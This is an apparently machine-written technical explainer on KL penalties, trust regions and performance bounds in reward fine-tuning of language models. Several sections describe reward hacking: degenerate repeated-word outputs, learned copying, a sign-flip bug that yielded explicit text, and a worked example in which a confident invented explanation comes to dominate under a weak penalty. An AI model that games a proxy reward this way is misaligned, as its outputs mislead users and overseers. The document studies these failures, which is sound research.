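# KL penalties and trust regions in reward fine-tuning: what the performance bounds guarantee and where they are loose

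## Reward fine-tuning and the measures of distance it uses

Reward fine-tuning adjusts an already capable language model or image generator so that its outputs earn a higher score. The score may come from a second network that predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as a program that compares the last line of a solution with the known answer. Either kind of score can be wrong, and training hard on a faulty score can leave a model that produces high-scoring nonsense. Developers therefore limit how far training moves the model. They usually measure this distance by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the same outputs. Some theorems use such distances to bound the drop in performance that a small move can cause, and others use them to bound the error in an estimate of improvement. Many of these bounds become very loose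 at the distances that real training runs cover.

### The training loop

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining it learns to predict the next token of a large body of text, but this alone does not make it a good assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how a pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B, continues a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gives George W. Bush's name, then goes on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. The fine-tuned Tülu 3 405B answers in two sentences.

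Each round of reward fine-tuning begins with a batch of prompts. The model samples one or more outputs for each prompt, and the reward function gives every output a number. An update to the model's parameters then makes the high-scoring outputs likelier and the low-scoring ones less likely, and the next round samples from the updated model. Researchers call the model under training the *policy*, and regard it as a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over outputs $y$ given a prompt $x$. The aim is to maximise the expected reward $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$. Nobody can differentiate through the act of sampling a word, but a standard identity gets round the difficulty:

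$$\nabla J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The update thus pushes up each sampled output's log-probability in proportion to its score. Relative scores make the update less noisy than raw scores, so a common method samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*). If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.

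A text output of $T$ tokens is a sequence of $T$ choices, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those choices:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid s_t),\qquad s_t=(x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The state $s_t$ is the prompt together with everything generated so far. Every state has its own distribution over the whole vocabulary, which ran to 50,257 tokens in the version of GPT-2 that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used. The reward usually arrives only once, after the last token. (In image generators a series of denoising steps takes the place of the series of tokens.)

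### Proxy reward and true reward

Training maximises a *proxy reward*, which only approximates the *true reward*, meaning what the designers want from an output. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built a typical proxy from about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They fitted a network, the reward model, so that the difference between two summaries' scores predicts the log odds that a person prefers the first. Such a network has limited capacity and learns from a fairly narrow range of summaries, so its scores may be wrong for outputs unlike its training data.

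The people who supply the comparisons are a second source of error. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarisers had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which they did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers still preferred the results to human-written summaries in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward model had learned the labelers' judgements well enough, but those were not the judgements the researchers wanted. Stiennon and colleagues later instructed and monitored their labelers much more closely. On a subset of the comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

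*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward. Ziegler and colleagues produced it deliberately by fine-tuning a model to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward and no limit on how far the model could move from the original. The model reached a mean score of about +8.0, which corresponds to 99.97% certainty that the text is positive. Its continuations were strings of words such as "easily easily easily", and every example they print has the same string, regardless of the passage before it.

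### Three divergences

To limit movement one has to measure it. Let $P$ be the new distribution over outputs, $Q$ the old one, and $w(y)=P(y)/Q(y)$ the factor by which the probability of output $y$ has changed. The three measures that matter for the bounds are all averages of some function of $w$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log w],\qquad \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}|w-1|,\qquad \chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{Q}[(w-1)^2].$$

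KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to an output, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the total variation is 0.2, the probability of any kind of output has changed by at most 20 percentage points. Chi-squared divergence is the average squared relative change in probability.

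Take a model that answers a question with "yes" or "no". Before training it says "yes" with probability 0.1, and afterwards with probability 0.3, so $w$ is 3 for "yes" and 7/9 for "no". Then

- total variation is $\tfrac12(0.1\times 2+0.9\times\tfrac29)=0.2$;
- KL divergence is $0.3\log 3+0.7\log\tfrac79=0.330-0.176=0.154$ nats;
- chi-squared divergence is $0.1\times 2^2+0.9\times(\tfrac29)^2=0.444$.

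Now suppose that "yes" had started from one chance in a thousand and gained the same 20 percentage points.

| Probability of "yes" | Total variation | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.200 | 0.154 | 0.444 |
| 0.001 to 0.201 | 0.200 | 0.887 | 40.04 |

Total variation is the same in both rows, but in the second row KL divergence is nearly six times as large and chi-squared divergence is ninety times as large. This difference matters because reward hacking often looks like the second row, where an output that the original model almost never produced becomes common. KL divergence depends on the probability ratio only through its logarithm, which grows slowly.

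KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments. In the first row, it is 0.154 nats from the new distribution to the old and 0.116 nats the other way. Lambert points out in *Regularization*, a chapter of the same textbook, that the common phrase "KL distance" is imprecise, and this asymmetry is one reason. The usual penalty is the divergence from the policy to the original model. It is high where the policy puts probability on outputs that were unlikely under the original model, and infinite where the original model gave them no probability. This direction is also easy to estimate, since the samples come from the policy itself. Training code adds up the log-probabilities of the generated tokens under each model and subtracts the original model's sum from the policy's. The result for a single output can be negative, although the average over outputs cannot.

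### Pinsker's inequality and the chain rule

Total variation is the easiest of the three to interpret, and KL divergence is the one that training code reports. Pinsker's inequality connects them:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

The right-hand side is 0.277 in the first row of the table and 0.666 in the second, while the true value is 0.2 in both. At 2 nats the right-hand side reaches 1, the maximum possible total variation, so from there on the inequality is vacuous. There is also no general upper bound on KL divergence in terms of total variation. If a policy puts 1% of its probability on an output that was previously impossible, it has moved by only 0.01 in total variation but by an infinite amount in KL divergence.

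How quickly does a training run use up 2 nats? The answer depends on length, through the chain rule. Since the probability of an output is a product over tokens, the log-ratio of two models' probabilities is a sum over tokens, and averaging over the policy's samples gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

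where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model. The divergence over whole outputs is exactly the sum of the token-level divergences, with the average taken over the partial outputs that the policy, and not the original model, tends to produce.

Ziegler and colleagues tuned their positive-sentiment model to a KL divergence of 10 nats from the original, on continuations of 24 tokens. That is about 0.42 nats per token, so Pinsker's inequality caps the average token-level total variation at 0.46, a weak but real limit. The inequality gives no limit for whole continuations, because it becomes vacuous at 2 nats, a fifth of the measured divergence. The contrast is sharper for longer outputs. A response of 1,000 tokens that drifts by only 0.01 nats per token also accumulates 10 nats, even though the two models' distributions hardly differ at a typical token.

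The other two measures do not add up in this way. Total variation over whole outputs is at most the expected sum of the token-level values, but this sum soon passes 1, the largest value total variation can take. Chi-squared divergence compounds across tokens. If the token choices are independent, $1+\chi^2$ for the whole output is the product of the token-level values of $1+\chi^2$, so a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 at each of 1,000 tokens gives roughly 21,000 for the whole output. A value for any of these divergences is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is for a token or a whole output.

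### Two restraints with different anchors

A training run often has two limits on how far the policy moves, and they are easy to confuse because practitioners may use KL divergence for both.

One limit holds the policy near a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood when reward fine-tuning began. Training replaces the reward $r$ with

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

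The average of the second term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model, so the *penalty coefficient* $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence. The best policy under this objective has a closed form, the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Stiennon and colleagues say that the term keeps outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained and discourages *mode collapse*, the concentration of the policy on a few outputs. A bonus for variety alone does not keep outputs close to that training data. When Ziegler and colleagues dropped the reference model and rewarded entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability, the score was again about +8.0 and the text was again gibberish.

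The other limit keeps each update close to the *rollout policy* $\mu$, the version of the model that generated the current batch of samples. Developers cannot measure the expected reward of the new policy $\pi$ before sampling from it, so they estimate its improvement from the current batch, reweighting each token by the ratio $\pi(y_t\mid s_t)/\mu(y_t\mid s_t)$. This estimate, called the *surrogate objective*, is accurate when $\pi$ is close to $\mu$. It gets worse as they move apart, because $\pi$ starts to produce partial outputs that $\mu$ rarely produced, and the batch contains few examples of them. The *trust region* is the set of policies close enough to $\mu$ for the estimate to be reliable.

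The policy being trained normally differs somewhat from the rollout policy, which generated the samples. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over every batch, so only the first pass used samples from the current policy. Qi and colleagues describe another cause, specific to large modern systems, which generate text with one program and compute updates with another. The two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm in both of the early OpenAI studies, keeps updates near the rollout policy by clipping the ratio of the probabilities that the current and rollout policies assign to each token.

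If the reward were perfect, developers would not need the reference model to protect against reward errors, though they might still want it to preserve variety. Updates from stale samples could still fail. If developers could compute any policy's expected proxy reward exactly, they would need no trust region, and the policy would begin to exploit the proxy's flaws sooner. Neither the limit on distance from the reference model nor the limit on each update implies the other. A thousand updates, each well inside its trust region, can move the policy very far from the reference model because the rollout policy moves too. Conversely, a policy that has drifted 10 nats from the reference model and returns to it in one step reduces its penalty to zero but leaves the trust region.

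The penalty for diverging from the reference model limits how far the policy moves, but not in which direction. Ziegler and colleagues discovered this by accident when a coding error reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place. They had instructed labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so overnight the model learned to write nothing else, in fluent prose, even when the opening passage was innocent.

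### Early history

KL control, the practice of maximising a reward while penalising divergence from a prior policy, came into sequence generation from control theory. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, kept a fixed copy as the prior, and fine-tuned another copy on hand-written rules of music theory. The share of notes in excessively repeated passages fell from 63% to almost nothing. They distinguished their fixed prior from earlier methods that stay close to the previous iteration's policy, the same distinction as that between the reference model and the rollout policy. They also encountered reward hacking. In a second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules, the model could exploit the reward by emitting long chains of carbon atoms, and they had to add penalties by hand. Ziegler and colleagues applied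 the KL penalty to a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters and replaced the written rules with a reward learned from human choices. After 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the fine-tuned continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. Stiennon and colleagues then applied the method to larger models. Labelers preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned only from examples.

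The two restraints are no longer always used together. The penalty towards a reference model remains the most popular choice for rewards based on human preferences, but many developers of reasoning models, whose rewards come from automatic checks, have removed it. In *Lecture 10*, a talk that accompanies the textbook, Lambert attributes the change partly to the checks, which he considers much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. He also attributes it partly to long tasks with many tool calls, in which drift from the rollout policy causes the failures that developers now struggle with. In his own group's training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and the group set $\beta$ to zero.

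## The KL penalty towards a reference model

Most of the KL penalty's effects and limits follow from the closed form of the optimal policy, although real training only approaches that policy.

### Deriving the optimal policy

For a single prompt $x$, training maximises

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

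Both terms are averages over the policy's outputs, so they fit under one expectation:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The last expression would be a KL divergence if the denominator summed to 1 over all outputs. It sums instead to

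$$Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and the objective becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the identity also applies when the network cannot represent $\pi^*$, in which case the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest KL divergence to $\pi^*$.

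Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, because the constant cancels when we divide by $Z(x)$. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so $\beta$ is only meaningful relative to the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that its scores had a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's outputs, then used $\beta=0.03$ for summaries of Reddit posts. With these settings, an increase of one standard deviation in reward offsets 33 nats of KL divergence. If two summaries are equally likely under the reference model and one scores a standard deviation higher, the optimal policy makes it about $3\times10^{14}$ times more likely than the other.

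Training stops well short of such a policy. On a task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. A policy trained on 2 million continuations earned clearly less than the estimated optimum at the same KL divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds that periodically resetting the reference model works better than lowering $\beta$ on a schedule, although the two methods have the same optimum in theory.

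### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. For example, suppose $\beta=1$ and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reply is inoffensive. The reference model gives reply A with probability 0.8 and reply B with probability 0.2, and A is inoffensive with probability 0.5 and B with probability 1. Multiplying each reply's two probabilities gives 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, so $Z=0.6$, and the posterior gives A two-thirds and B one-third. These are the reference model's probabilities for A and B given that the reply is inoffensive.

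Training then amounts to variational inference, which fits a tractable distribution to a posterior. The penalised objective is a lower bound on $\log Z$, which is $\log 0.6$ here, and the bound is exact when the policy equals the posterior.

The analogy is less helpful for choosing $\beta$. Setting $\beta=0.5$ squares the evidence factor, as if a second independent observation had confirmed the first. Setting $\beta=0.03$ raises it to about the power 33, which amounts to counting one observation 33 times and would need a justification. Reward model scores are also not log-probabilities, since training fixes only their differences. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers limited guidance on such settings. They add that it does not explain why expected reward is observed to rise roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

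Korbak and colleagues' main argument for the penalty is that without it, if one output has the highest reward, the policy that maximises expected reward gives that output every time. They stress that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent this, because any probability placed on a second-best output lowers the expected reward. They concede that one might want only the best output in translation or summarisation, but reply that a full distribution also conveys the model's uncertainty, and that a model's single most probable output is often poor.

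When several outputs share the highest reward, as they do whenever an automatic check marks answers right or wrong, the unpenalised objective permits collapse but does not require it. Every policy that gives only correct answers is optimal, whether it repeats one of them or uses them all. Dymetman shows that with a KL penalty, as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers, with their relative frequencies unchanged. This limit is the closest to the reference model of all policies that are always correct.

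Korbak and colleagues go further and conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They cite methods that minimise a different divergence to a target distribution, cannot be written as reward maximisation, and get comparable results. Their argument is a reason to think about which distribution training should aim for, but the posterior is not necessarily a good target, because all errors in the reward carry over to it.

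### A hack and a good rare answer

Suppose a user asks why a program crashes, and the reference model has three possible answers: a vague reply with probability 0.70, a partial fix with probability 0.29, and a confident but invented explanation with probability 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 4. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, so the third answer is a hack.

| Policy | Vague reply | Partial fix | Invented explanation | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL (nats) |
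|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 2 | 55.9% | 38.2% | 5.9% | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 34.4% | 38.8% | 26.8% | 1.46 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 2.1% | 6.6% | 91.3% | 3.72 | 0.07 | 3.95 |

For $\beta=1$, the unnormalised weights are $0.70$, $0.29e=0.788$ and $0.01e^4=0.546$. Dividing each by their sum, 2.034, gives the percentages in the table.

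The mean proxy reward rises as the penalty weakens. The mean true reward peaks at about 0.41, near $\beta=1.3$, and then falls almost to zero. This is *over-optimisation*, the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. The ratio between any two answers shows why the change is so abrupt:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\;e^{(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))/\beta}.$$

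The partial fix starts out 29 times as likely as the hack, which has 3 more units of proxy reward. Those 3 units multiply the hack's relative probability by 4.5 at $\beta=2$, by 20 at $\beta=1$ and by 403 at $\beta=0.5$. The hack becomes more likely than the partial fix when $\beta$ falls below 0.89.

Suppose instead that the third answer is a complete and correct fix, with a true reward of 4, that the reference model finds only once in a hundred tries. The percentages in the table stay the same, because the formula uses only the reference probability and the proxy reward, which haven't changed. But $\beta=0.5$ is now the best of the three settings, and $\beta=2$ forgoes most of the available improvement. The penalty reweights the reference model without distinguishing a hack from a good answer that is equally rare and has the same proxy reward. To choose $\beta$ well, developers need some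 idea of whether their high-scoring rare outputs are hacks or good answers.

The reweighting also explains why the Reddit and news summarisers ended up copying. Ziegler and colleagues found that the original model opened its summary with the first three words of the source in 1.3% of Reddit posts and 10.4% of news articles. After fine-tuning, the figures were 28.3% and 77.6%. They suggest that the original model's copied summaries were usually accurate, so training reinforced copying that the model already did. Copying did not require text that was unlikely under the original model, so the penalty did little to prevent it.

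### Penalty, limit and adjustable coefficient

Developers could instead limit the KL divergence to a fixed amount $\delta$ and maximise the reward within that limit. If the optimal policy for some $\beta$ has a KL divergence of exactly $\delta$, it is also optimal under the limit. Any policy within the limit that had a higher reward would have a penalty no larger than this policy's, so its penalised objective would be higher, which is impossible. The policy for $\beta=1$ in the table is therefore also the best one within a limit of 0.75 nats. As $\beta$ falls, the KL divergence of the optimum rises continuously, so every limit has a matching $\beta$ until the limit stops binding. In the example this happens at $\log 100=4.6$ nats, where the policy can give the third answer every time.

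A fixed penalty and a fixed KL limit give the same policy only for a given reward function. If the reward model's error gets worse and the hack's proxy reward rises from 4 to 8, the hack's share rises from 27% to 95% with $\beta$ fixed at 1. With the limit fixed at 0.75 nats, the share cannot exceed 29%, however high the reward. The limit does worse when the rewards hardly differ. If the three rewards were 0, 0.01 and 0.04, a penalty with $\beta=1$ would leave the policy almost unchanged, but the limit would give the same policy as for 0, 1 and 4, with a hack share of 27%. A fixed penalty is therefore safer when large rewards are trustworthy and small differences are noise, while a limit is safer when the largest rewards are suspect.

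They also spread the divergence differently over prompts. With right-or-wrong rewards, if the reference model answers correctly with probability $A$, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer, $A/(1-A)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$. Dymetman uses this to calculate the $\beta$ that gives 90% correct answers. It is about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time, while a reference model that already scores 90% needs no training. A single run includes prompts of every difficulty, so the same $\beta$ has very different effects on different prompts. The table uses $\beta\approx0.23$, which multiplies the odds by 81.

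| Correct under the reference model | Correct under the optimum | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.8% | 0.63 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.76 |
| 0.1% | 7.5% | 0.25 |

Limiting the average KL divergence over all prompts would select the same policy as this single $\beta$, while limiting it separately for each prompt would amount to using a different $\beta$ for each.

In practice the same $\beta$ does not even lead to the same KL divergence twice. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with different random seeds ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target, such as 10 nats for the positive-sentiment model and 6 for vivid description, and let a controller adjust $\beta$:

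$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

$\beta$ rises when the measured divergence is above the target and falls when it is below. Clipping caps each change at 2%, so $\beta$ takes about 35 adjustments to double. If the controller settles, it acts like a limit on the divergence that the policy always reaches. A true limit would let the policy stop early, whereas the controller keeps lowering $\beta$ until the divergence reaches the target, whether or not the reward justifies the move.

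Because the controller responds slowly, the KL term can also grow until it dominates the reward. This happened in a PPO run described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), where the reward began to drop midway, after the policy had already moved far from the original model. A controller doesn't guarantee the final distance either. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control and still had to discard every run that ended above 20 nats, because in the researchers' experience such runs tended to produce repetitive reward hacking. According to Lambert, most developers have gone back to a small fixed $\beta$, if they use the penalty at all.

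### Three reasons for the penalty

Researchers usually give three reasons for the penalty: it keeps outputs where the reward model is accurate, it keeps the text fluent, and it keeps the outputs varied. A small rearrangement shows where the last two come from:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\,H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

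where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. The entropy term favours variety, and the other term favours text that the reference model considers likely.

The evidence is strongest for fluency. Ziegler and colleagues got gibberish without the penalty. They asked labelers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports poor human ratings with no penalty or with a coefficient of 2. A small penalty, with a coefficient around 0.01 to 0.02, worked best even though the training mix included ordinary pretraining text, which also helps keep the model's output close to natural language.

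Fluency may need less protection when the reward comes from an automatic check. Lambert shows a run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with $\beta=0$, in which the reward climbed over about a million samples while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he considers healthy. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several studies that report better performance with no KL term. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) argues that the penalty obstructs progress when the task requires moving far from the reference model, but that removing it is often unwise because the model may collapse into incoherent output.

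The argument that the penalty keeps the proxy reward accurate is weaker, because a modest KL divergence can turn a negligible average error into a large one. In the three-answer example, the proxy is wrong only about the rare hack, which it overrates by 4, so its average error on the reference model's answers is 0.04. The average error rises to 1.07 under the optimal policy for $\beta=1$ and to 3.65 for $\beta=0.5$.

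Ziegler and colleagues trained some policies against a reward model fitted only to the original model's outputs, and others against one that they kept updating with labels on the current policy's outputs. This comparison tests the penalty directly, because the updates should make little difference if the penalty keeps the policy where the first reward model is accurate. On the two style tasks, labelers detected no difference. On both summarisation tasks, however, they preferred the policy trained with the updated reward model about two times in three, and the Reddit summaries from the policy trained against the fixed one were often inaccurate. The researchers warn that their runs varied considerably, but the result suggests that a penalty can keep a policy close enough to the reward model's training data on a simple task and fail to do so on a harder one.

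For variety, the formula gives a precise but narrow guarantee: answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. Small differences in reward can still remove one of them when $\beta$ is low, and a network that cannot represent the optimum loses even the guarantee. Dymetman demonstrated this with three-token sequences that counted as correct if the first and last tokens matched, and a model that chose the last token without access to the first. At $\beta=0.1$ the trained model put 97% of its probability on one of the nine correct sequences. (Larger models and real tasks raise further questions about diversity, which need their own treatment.)

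### Poor and narrow reference models

The optimal policy is a reweighted reference model, so an output with zero reference probability stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, but making a good answer likely when its reference probability is one in a million can still add up to 13.8 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 13.8 units of reward at $\beta=1$.

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) studies an extreme case in simulated robots, where policies choose continuous movements from a normal distribution and reference policies are fitted to a few expert demonstrations. If policy and reference have the same variance $\sigma^2$ but means that differ by $d$, the KL divergence is $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. A difference of 0.1 gives 0.5 nats when the variance is 0.01 and 5 nats when it is 0.001.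 The gradient of the penalty with respect to $d$ is also inversely proportional to the variance.

Rudner and colleagues found that when a neural network was fitted to demonstrations to serve as the reference policy, its predicted variance collapsed towards zero in situations the demonstrations did not cover. The penalty was therefore strongest where the reference policy was least reliable. To isolate the cause, they fixed the reference policy's mean actions, which achieved 60% of the best performance, and changed only its variance. As the variance shrank, the penalty and its gradients exploded, and learning slowed or failed. At variances below 0.001, the computation overflowed.

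A minimum variance keeps the divergence finite, but it does not make the reference policy less certain in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones. Rudner and colleagues compared reference policies with identical average movements but different uncertainty estimates on a task in which a simulated hand opens a door. With estimates from neural networks, the trained policy succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse, even with a minimum variance of about 0.01. With a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The average movements alone succeeded about 80% of the time, so a badly calibrated reference policy made the trained policy worse than simple imitation.

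The result only partly applies to language models. A language model chooses from a finite vocabulary, so the formula for normal distributions does not apply, and a model pretrained on a wide range of text has a much broader distribution than one fitted to 25 demonstrations. But heavy fine-tuning on a small set of example answers before the reward stage can narrow the reference model in the same way. The penalty would then be large for departures from the style of those answers, even though nobody chose that style for its merits.

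Adding more reference models sounds like a remedy, and *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact optimum for it. If training penalises a weighted average of the KL divergences to several reference models, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\prod_i\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}(y\mid x)^{\alpha_i},$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ sum to 1. The product is a weighted geometric mean, which stays small if any of its factors is tiny. With two equally weighted reference models that give a good answer probabilities of 0.29 and 0.0001, the geometric mean before normalisation is 0.005, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.145. One narrow reference model can thus largely cancel the breadth of the other.

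The same paper's performance guarantees also depend on how broad the reference model is. They assume a cap on the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, either for every policy or for every policy within a given KL divergence of the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the exact optimum satisfies such a cap, because $Z(x)$ is at least 1 and the ratio is therefore at most $e^{R/\beta}$. In the three-answer example with $\beta=1$, the cap is 55 and the largest actual ratio is 27. With the same rewards and $\beta=0.03$, the cap is about $10^{58}$, which is too large to be a practical restriction.

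## The trust-region bound on improvement and its growth with length

The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from the reference model over a whole training run. At each update, developers must also judge the new policy $\pi$ from outputs that the rollout policy $\mu$ generated. A theorem from classical reinforcement learning bounds the error in that judgement, and an update whose estimated improvement exceeds the bound is certain to raise the expected reward. But the bound grows with output length, and for responses of several thousand tokens it is larger than the whole range of the reward unless the policy barely changes.

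### The performance-difference identity

Take a single prompt, and let $V(s_t)$ be the expected final reward when $\mu$ continues from the partial output $s_t$. Adding a token $y_t$ leads to the next state $s_{t+1}$, and the *advantage* of that token is the change it makes to the expected reward:

$$A(s_t,y_t)=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

Before the first token, $V$ is the expected reward of $\mu$. After the last token, it is the reward the output actually earns. The advantages along an output therefore add up to its reward minus $J(\mu)$. Averaging over the outputs that $\pi$ generates gives

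$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi}\big[A(s_t,y_t)\big].$$

This is the performance-difference identity, which Qi and colleagues credit to Kakade and Langford (2002). It is exact for any two policies, however far apart.

In a two-token example, each token is "a" or "b", and the reward is 1 for "aa" and 0 otherwise. The rollout policy $\mu$ chooses "a" with probability 0.5 each time, so its expected reward is 0.25. The new policy $\pi$ chooses "a" with probability 0.6 and earns 0.36. Under $\mu$, the expected reward is 0.25 at the start, 0.5 after a first "a" and 0 after a first "b". The first token's advantage is therefore +0.25 for "a" and −0.25 for "b", which averages 0.05 under $\pi$. After a first "a", the second token's advantages are ±0.5 and average 0.1 under $\pi$, which reaches that state 60% of the time. The total is $0.05+0.06=0.11$, which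 is exactly the improvement from 0.25 to 0.36.

### The surrogate objective

The identity averages over the states that $\pi$ visits, but the batch contains only states that $\mu$ visited. The surrogate objective keeps the batch's states and changes only the choice of token within each one:

$$L_\mu(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi}\big[A(s_t,y_t)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[r(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

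In the two-token example, $\mu$ reaches the state after an opening "a" only half the time, so the surrogate is $0.05+0.05=0.10$, which is 0.01 less than the true improvement.

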